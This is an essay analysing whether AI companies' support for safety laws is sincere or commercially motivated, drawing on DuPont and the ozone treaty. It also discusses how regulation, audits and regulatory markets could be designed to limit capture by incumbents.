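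Amodei's early record is more mixed. In October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he met staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to argue about AI risk. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so he was interested in the subject long before he had that company to protect. But he often took the sceptical side. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described an AI that, instead of making people happy, maximises the number of smiling faces by filling the universe with them. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt found this class of failure implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions.

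In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he doubted that having parts nobody could understand would necessarily make an AI dangerous. He also recalled that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology for safety reasons, and said people there were more concerned than he thought justifiable. Ten years later, he warned the Senate about AI and biological weapons.

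Amodei became more worried as he acquired a stake in the industry, but the technology also changed enormously between 2013 and 2023, and either could explain why he changed his mind. Altman thanked "especially Dario" for reading drafts of the 2015 posts, which shows that Amodei was still engaged with the question, though not that he agreed with everything in them.

The best early evidence at DeepMind concerns Shane Legg, who founded the company with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence*, ends by discussing the implications of superintelligent machines, so he was working on the subject before he had a company. His plainest warning came in a 2011 interview with the blogging site LessWrong, slightly too late for this test. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human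 extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

DeepMind was then a young start-up with no dominant product to protect, so it is hard to see what it would have gained from the warning. Legg later told TIME that he used to raise the risks with people to see how they reacted, because many found the idea "completely bonkers". Voicing a fear that made him sound strange is unlikely to have been a marketing strategy. But this is Legg's recollection, and it isn't evidence of what Hassabis believed.

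A leader's long-held belief that AI is dangerous shows that he did not make up the danger to win a particular law, but it does not explain why he prefers one law to another ten years later. Someone who founds a company because of a belief can also later have a business reason to keep holding it.

### Rules that bind their supporter

Support for a rule is stronger evidence of sincerity if the rule places a real burden on the supporter and spares its rivals. SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did, so the company's endorsement is closer to the first row of the Bayes table than to the second.

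Musk's support for SB 1047 seems to go against his interests, since the bill would have covered xAI. But he sued OpenAI, a competitor, that same year, and a company that is behind may gain from a rule that slows everyone if it slows the leader most. A developer may also recover the cost of complying with a strict law by marketing itself to banks and hospitals as the careful one.

This test can also be unfair to sincere companies. A company that fears a catastrophe will want the law to cover every developer that could cause one, including its rivals. Wanting rivals to follow the same rules therefore doesn't show whether a company is a bootlegger or sincere.

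### Private and public positions

A company's public support is suspect if it lobbies the other way in private. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024) names ExxonMobil, Glencore and Stellantis among firms that publicly promised to become greener while quietly lobbying against climate action. ExxonMobil had given $1 million to the carbon tax campaign, but the paper cites a video in which one of the company's lobbyists described fighting climate science through "shadow groups" and targeting influential senators to weaken President Biden's climate proposals.

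Altman's private emails from 2015 are consistent with his blog posts. In May he told Musk that the new project would "aggressively support all regulation". In June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", in an email from a court case between the two men that is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The two had also discussed a public letter on regulation. Altman wanted to release it only after the lab was under way, and to present it as something he had been thinking about because of the new work. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

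The plan for the letter shows that Altman was thinking about presentation, but sincere campaigners have to do that too. A bigger problem is that he was trying to recruit Musk, who was worried about AI himself, so the emails, though private, could still have been a sales pitch.

The private documents that become public are also a biased selection. A litigant publishes the emails that help its case, and a leaker usually wants to embarrass someone. A draft may reflect its author's opinion more than the company's.

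### When interests change

A company's support is probably strategic if it shifts whenever the company's interests do. Kennard gives an example from Colorado. Xcel Energy, the state's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. The company then discovered that the rule hurt its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, much more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007 Xcel joined the campaign for a stricter requirement.

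OpenAI moved in the other direction when Altman turned against mandatory approval before release. In 2015 he had doubted that "a little bit of regulation" would make American companies lose their lead, but by 2025 that risk was his main objection. One would expect this change if his earlier support was a hedge, since the political pressure for strict rules had largely gone by then. But a licence is an odd hedge, because hedgers usually propose something less burdensome than the rule they fear. He may also have thought, correctly, that competition from China had become more serious.

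A change of position can have other innocent causes. Genovese and Tvinnereim argue in *Who Opposes Climate Regulation?* (2018) that firms' support for a climate policy may rise in its first phase and turn into opposition as the policy gets stricter. A company that supports a mild law and opposes a strict one may therefore not have changed its mind. In Kennard's model, even a firm that would gain from regulation spends almost nothing on lobbying when the policymaker has no interest in regulating. This makes a company's silence under a government hostile to regulation weak evidence of insincerity, though Altman was not silent.

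Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the Trump administration was hostile to regulation, which makes it less likely that the company was hedging against federal regulation. But stricter regulation was still a real threat in California, where Wiener had already got a stricter bill to the governor's desk, so Anthropic may have been hedging against state regulation.

### Restraint without a law

A company that fears its own technology can hold back before any law requires it. Anthropic's training delay is the clearest recent example. The company announced it eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had new shareholders to satisfy. But a developer may describe a delay as caution when its chips or product would not have been ready anyway, and outsiders rarely have the figures to check this claim.

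A company's restraint can suggest that its support is sincere, but a lack of restraint is much weaker evidence against sincerity. In the safety race described earlier, a company that was careful while its rivals rushed did worse than if it had rushed too. A sincere company might also decide to keep pace because falling behind would let a less responsible company lead.

### An equally safe rule that excludes fewer competitors

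Suppose two bills require every licence applicant to pass the same safety tests, but one charges each applicant a fee of $5 million and the other charges a fee in proportion to revenue. The public is equally safe under both, but the second is much easier on start-ups. An incumbent that supports the first bill and opposes the second can't easily cite safety as the reason.

In principle this is the best of the six tests, because safety stays the same while the commercial advantage changes. Low-sulphur coal made such a comparison possible for the scrubber rule. In AI, however, it is hard to find two rules that everyone agrees are equally safe. Compute and capability thresholds, for example, exclude different competitors but also miss different dangers. Even in the fee example, a large company might prefer the flat fee simply because it would pay less. It could also publicly accept the fairer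 bill because it expected neither bill to pass.

### The tests applied to four companies

Opposition can also be strategic. *Breaking Ranks*, a study of business coalitions and climate policy, describes firms that adopt "strategic opposition" to a rule because of their relations with other businesses. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have mostly opposed safety laws, so the tests have to be applied to their opposition instead. It would be more convincing if they had opposed such laws before they had a stake, or if they opposed rules from which they would profit.

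| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief came before the interest | Yes, for Altman, by some months | Partly. Amodei debated the risks in 2013 but doubted several of them. | Evidence missing. Zuckerberg's dismissive remark dates from 2016, when the company already did AI research. | Evidence missing |
| Position goes against its own advantage | Mixed. Altman asked for rules on the leaders in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047. | Partly. It endorsed SB 53, at little cost. | No clear case | Partly. It opposed licensing soon after it reportedly bought OpenAI shares, but it also funds start-ups. |
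| Same position in private | Mixed. The 2015 emails match the posts, but in 2022 it privately sought lighter European duties. | Mixed. Its draft bill made the power to block models harder to use than Amodei's essay suggested. | Evidence missing on internal views. Its known lobbying fits its speeches. | Evidence missing |
| Steady when interests change | No | Mostly. It still wanted federal rules after losing two models to a federal order, but with more protection for developers. | Evidence missing. Its opposition was fairly steady, but so was its interest in open weights during the main disputes. | Evidence missing |
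| Restraint without a law | Some. It tested GPT-4 for over six months before release. | Yes, at an unknown cost | Evidence missing | Doesn't apply, as it doesn't train frontier models |
| Accepts an equally safe rule that excludes fewer competitors | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Evidence missing |

Altman's early beliefs are unusually well documented, but OpenAI's record since then is the least consistent. Anthropic does better than OpenAI overall, though mostly on tests where it had little to lose or where its potential loss is unknown. The most damaging evidence against Anthropic is its draft bill, which it circulated privately when Congress might have used the text. The records of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have too many gaps to judge. Their opponents can show that both firms would save money if safety laws failed, but not that the firms would hold different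 views without that saving.

Adding up the entries to get a score would be misleading, because the same fact can count for a company in one row and against it in another. Anthropic's existing safety framework, for instance, is an example of voluntary restraint, but it also made SB 53 easy for the company to support.

### Mixed motives

The Bayes example sorts companies into sincere and strategic ones, but most real cases probably fall in between. An executive might support a safety law because he fears an accident, and work harder for it because it would also hurt a competitor. Without that advantage, he might still have endorsed the law but not sent a lobbyist. His support would be partly sincere, and the tests could give different results without any being wrong.

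Self-deception is harder to detect. People find it easier to believe arguments that suit them, and the founder of an AI company has a strong interest in believing that the technology is dangerous and that his company is the right one to build it. Private emails don't help, because someone who has deceived himself will write the same thing in private as in public. It would be more revealing if his opinion changed when his interests did and he could give no other reason for the change.

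People within a company may also support the same law for different reasons, or not support it. Some employees of leading developers backed SB 1047 against their employers' position, and Amodei said he had not read the draft bill that his staff gave to congressional offices. In such cases, there may be no single motive to discover. The founder may want safety, the lawyers protection from lawsuits, the investors a higher share price, and the policy team a bill that can pass.

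In a June 2015 email to Musk, Altman proposed giving researchers at what became OpenAI shares in Y Combinator instead of a stake in what they built, which he thought would "eliminate some of the conflict". OpenAI's employees and investors now profit from the company itself. Even if Altman's beliefs haven't changed since then, he speaks for an organisation with the conflict of interest he was trying to reduce.

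## Does a mixed coalition produce a bad law?

A safety law can be worth having even if Anthropic or OpenAI profits from it, but its supporters' motives help predict its flaws. Yandle's bootleggers cared most about the details, so a law with a self-interested backer may have a sound purpose but include several provisions that serve the backer better than the public. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a well-documented example.

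### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that these gases rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs.

DuPont resisted regulation of CFCs for about a decade. It promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat. But according to *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman in 1975 as calling the theory of ozone depletion "a science fiction tale". In 1986 DuPont switched to supporting international limits. The next year, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve CFC production by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to end production by the same date.

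DuPont had a lot to gain from limits on CFCs, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) show in *There's Money in the Air*. Consumer pressure and federal rules had largely removed CFCs from American spray cans in the 1970s, which left producers with too many factories and little power to raise prices. DuPont had identified possible substitutes, which it expected to sell for five to ten times as much and which few competitors had the skill and money to make. But customers wouldn't pay for them while CFCs were cheap, so only government limits on CFCs could create a market. DuPont said something similar in public in its *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986). It complained that neither the market nor regulation gave companies a reason to commercialise substitutes, and estimated that with the right incentives they could do so in about five years.

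The treaty has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). It also favoured a handful of large producers over small ones, especially those in developing countries.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

Historians disagree about how much of DuPont's behaviour the money explains. DuPont said it had followed the science. In 1986 two of its own scientists found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. In March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think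 the company hardly needed to discuss them, because it had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that the panel's findings did not make any particular policy necessary. DuPont could have defended the limits it had just accepted, as most of the industries that used CFCs did.

The threat of an American law also mattered. NRDC, an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and won a settlement requiring a decision by 1986 on domestic CFC production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that the Reagan administration then wanted a treaty because a ban only in the United States would have put American companies at a disadvantage. DuPont's environmental manager thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. On this account, DuPont was hedging, much as Meckling describes.

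There is also a dispute with the scholar Edward Parson over whether DuPont already had substitutes. The blog post *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011) points out that DuPont identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. European producers suspected a technical breakthrough at the time. But Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's progress as limited, and the company had stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. The post also quotes the head of DuPont's CFC division on "an opportunity for a billion-pound market", but he said this in 1988, after governments had signed the treaty, so it is weak evidence about the 1986 decision.

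The timing suggests that profit alone did not change DuPont's position. The company had known about possible substitutes since the 1970s, but it changed its position only after British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. But a company interested only in profit might also have waited, because a worldwide limit was not politically possible before then.

### The details DuPont fought over

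DuPont argued about the details, as the model predicts. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. The 1987 treaty left out HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with them, and when environmental groups proposed banning many of them, it told Congress to be sceptical that other technologies could soon serve every use. The Cry Wolf Project quotes DuPont's testimony in January 1990 that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". The following year, DuPont executives were urging the EPA to move faster.

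The longer-term substitutes, HFCs, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. DuPont later supported phasing them out too. One of its managers said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that chemical companies "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, a 2015 DuPont spinoff, lobbied the EPA in 2017 to promote its next coolants and hold back greener ones.

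The treaty's design limited how much DuPont could gain. It restricted the harmful chemicals but, unlike the scrubber rule, did not require a particular replacement. DuPont planned to sell a new solvent to electronics companies, but those companies found they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesign the process so that no cleaning was needed. World consumption of the old solvent fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992. Other rules could still narrow the choice of replacement. By 1996, 90% of the German household refrigerator market used hydrocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer. Health and safety rules in the United States effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out, so American manufacturers kept buying from the chemical companies.

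### Thresholds and cheap models

An AI law is harder to design than a CFC law because regulators can weigh CFCs but can't yet measure a model's danger nearly as confidently. Legislators can limit regulatory capture in several ways, but companies can exploit each of them.

Thresholds based on compute or revenue, such as those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, spare small companies the cost of complying. A market leader could lobby for a threshold just low enough to cover its closest rival, and that rival could lobby for one just high enough to stay exempt.

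Compute thresholds also go out of date. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball estimates that any given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in two years. A fixed compute threshold then covers small companies' ordinary models, as everyone uses more computing power, and misses dangerous abilities that become possible below it. Ball prefers to regulate the leading companies instead of individual models, so that their duties would cover everything they develop.

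But a law that covers only the leading companies would leave a dangerous model from a small one unregulated. This is a particular problem for revenue thresholds, since a start-up with no customers could train such a model. The best answer is that the leaders usually reach a new capability first, which gives the government what Ball calls a "preview" of what many others will soon have. If tests at a large company showed that its model could help someone make a pathogen, the law could impose a narrow safety duty on every developer whose model could do the same, and the government could pay for small companies' tests. Without such a follow-up, exempting small companies only delays the problem by a year or two. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made the follow-up difficult, because officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them.

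### Tests, disclosure and expiry dates

A law can require an outcome and leave the method to the company, as the ozone treaty did. This helps newcomers with cheaper methods. But regulators can't wait for AI catastrophes to happen before they judge safety, so the law has to rely on test results, and the companies that know most about testing will have a lot of influence over the tests. Companies may also learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Carmakers, for example, built software that detected an emissions test and adjusted the engine to pass. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which develops a mathematical framework for rules that make developers prove their own compliance, warns that such rules may also make entry more expensive and strengthen well-funded incumbents.

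Requiring disclosure instead of permits removes the power to keep a competitor out, but also the power to stop a dangerous model. Under a disclosure rule, a company can write a safety plan so vague that it would be hard to violate.

An expiry date prevents an outdated rule from protecting incumbents indefinitely. However, it also lets opponents end the law just by blocking its renewal, and gives companies that profit from the law another chance to ask for better terms. The ozone treaty instead stayed in force while governments revised it as the evidence improved, eventually turning a partial cut into a full phase-out.

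Published lobbying records would show who asked for which wording. The Intercept could report on Chemours's meeting because the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had requested the EPA's records. If Congress published the draft bills it receives from companies, Anthropic's would have become public without a leak. Companies could respond by making more of their requests in conversation.

### Who checks the companies

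An auditor that depends on a company for business has a reason to be lenient. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, describes how this happened to credit-rating agencies. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the organisations whose bonds they rated. Clark and Hadfield cite evidence that after Standard & Poor's damaged its reputation by withdrawing faulty ratings, it recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

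Their other warning is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had let manufacturers' own employees do much of its safety work. A 2015 official investigation found that one inspector oversaw nearly 400 of these employees and had reviewed the work of only nine in a year.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that a new Illinois law will require frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and that California is about to start approving and supervising organisations that check AI risks. A developer that hires its own auditor can still look for a lenient one. The government could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers.

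Companies would then have more reason to influence the government agency. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that regulatory capture doesn't require corruption and often works through differences in expertise, people moving between jobs at the agency and in industry, and control of the agenda. An agency with its own experts is harder to mislead, but experts are expensive. Clark and Hadfield point out that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's total spending was about $6 billion.

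Letting the industry pay for its regulator solves the funding problem but makes the regulator depend on the industry. Ramzanali and Lenhart discuss how this applies to Hassabis's proposal for an AI version of FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. They argue that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress under a government agency's supervision. Even so, Better Markets, a group they quote, found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately.

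### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield propose that the government set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to decide how to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Companies could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They would not compete by lowering safety standards, because any regulator whose clients missed the government's targets could lose its licence. The government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

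Part of this already exists in an international programme for medical devices, under which a manufacturer pays one approved auditor to check its compliance with several countries' rules, and the governments audit the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, which shows that the programme was popular but doesn't show that devices became safer.

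Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They also say two or three companies developing a given type of AI would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators, which is a serious problem at the frontier. The threat to cancel a licence must also be believable. Governments found it very hard to stop relying on the big credit-rating agencies because so many financial rules referred to their ratings.

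*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that paying private regulators well doesn't ensure that they stay alert. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools, and AI companies can see its choice before they decide whether to be careful. In the main example, a regulator with good tools catches 60% of careless companies but runs at a loss of 1, while a regulator without them catches none and breaks even.

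Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each careless company that a regulator catches. If companies are careful only when the regulator is good, the good regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty, and still loses 1. So it gives up its tools, and the companies become careless again.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying 1.2 to every regulator and taking the money back from any that misses a careless company. A good regulator then earns 0.2, while a lax one earns nothing. This works only if the government can discover what the regulator missed, so it still needs its own experts. If the payment is too generous, regulators may also slow down companies whose products carry little risk. The simulation has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that copy their more successful peers, far more of both than the frontier is likely to have.

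### Ball's private governance plan

Ball's plan builds on regulatory markets but makes them voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and each would audit its developers once a year. A certified developer would be protected from tort lawsuits over harm from customers misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It could still be sued over its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing.

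Ball worries that groups outside the AI industry could also capture a regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may lose business to AI, and any of them could lobby a single powerful regulator to restrict it, which would make them bootleggers too in Yandle's terms. They might, for instance, ask for a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI's work.

The plan's main defence against lax oversight is collective punishment. If the commission finds a private body negligent, it can cancel the body's licence, and every developer the body certified loses its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a body known to be lenient. Ball also suggests requiring the bodies' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff may come from the industry.

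Collective punishment may be too severe to use. If one body certified most of the leading developers, cancelling its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and the commission would probably hesitate, much as governments did with the credit-rating agencies. Under the plan, victims would also give up a legal claim before anyone knows whether the audits work. A developer with too little money to be worth suing would have no reason to join.

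Some experts doubt that competition between overseers is desirable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours a single specialised insurer covering the few major developers against catastrophes, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. With only one insurer, developers could not look for a more lenient one. In a mutual, they would also share losses, which would give each a reason to worry about the others' safety, but they would own the insurer that sets a newcomer's premium.

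### Rules too weak to work

Legislators could also go too far in trying to avoid helping incumbents, because removing every provision that might benefit a large company could leave a law that protects nobody. For example, licences help incumbents more than the other rules compared earlier, but they can also stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

A weak rule can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps for hospitals. Safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it first, and the specialist can then raise it further. Each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. The two companies share revenue equal to the final level of safety, which means customers pay more for a safer product. The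 government can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

These are the results if they share the revenue equally:

| Rule | Safety when the developer finishes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

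In the second row, the developer knows the law will force the specialist to reach 0.49, so it spends nothing on safety. The final product is slightly less safe than without a law, and the developer earns about 30% more. Laufer and colleagues prove that this can happen however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some. It can't happen if the specialist's minimum is at least as high as the level the two would have reached anyway.

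The third row is better for everyone, but the companies could not have achieved it by promising each other to do more. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75, which would leave the developer worse off than with no agreement. A law prevents this, so a company may ask for regulation to make a business partner's promise reliable, without wanting to burden any competitor.

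The model leaves out competitors and harm to outsiders, and it assumes that companies always obey the law and that customers can recognise safety and will pay for it. It doesn't apply directly to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which regulate developers. It is more relevant to proposals to regulate only the uses of AI, as IBM suggested in 2023, and to the early lobbying by Google and Microsoft to move duties under the EU's AI Act from developers to the companies that deploy their systems. In the model, a developer would profit from that change if the remaining rules were weak.

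A government can keep a rule strict and tax the profits it creates. When limits on CFCs made the chemicals scarce, Congress left the phase-out intact and taxed the chemicals, which took some of the windfall DuPont would otherwise have earned. Congress could similarly charge AI companies for valuable licences, in proportion to their revenue, and spend the money on inspectors and on tests for smaller applicants.
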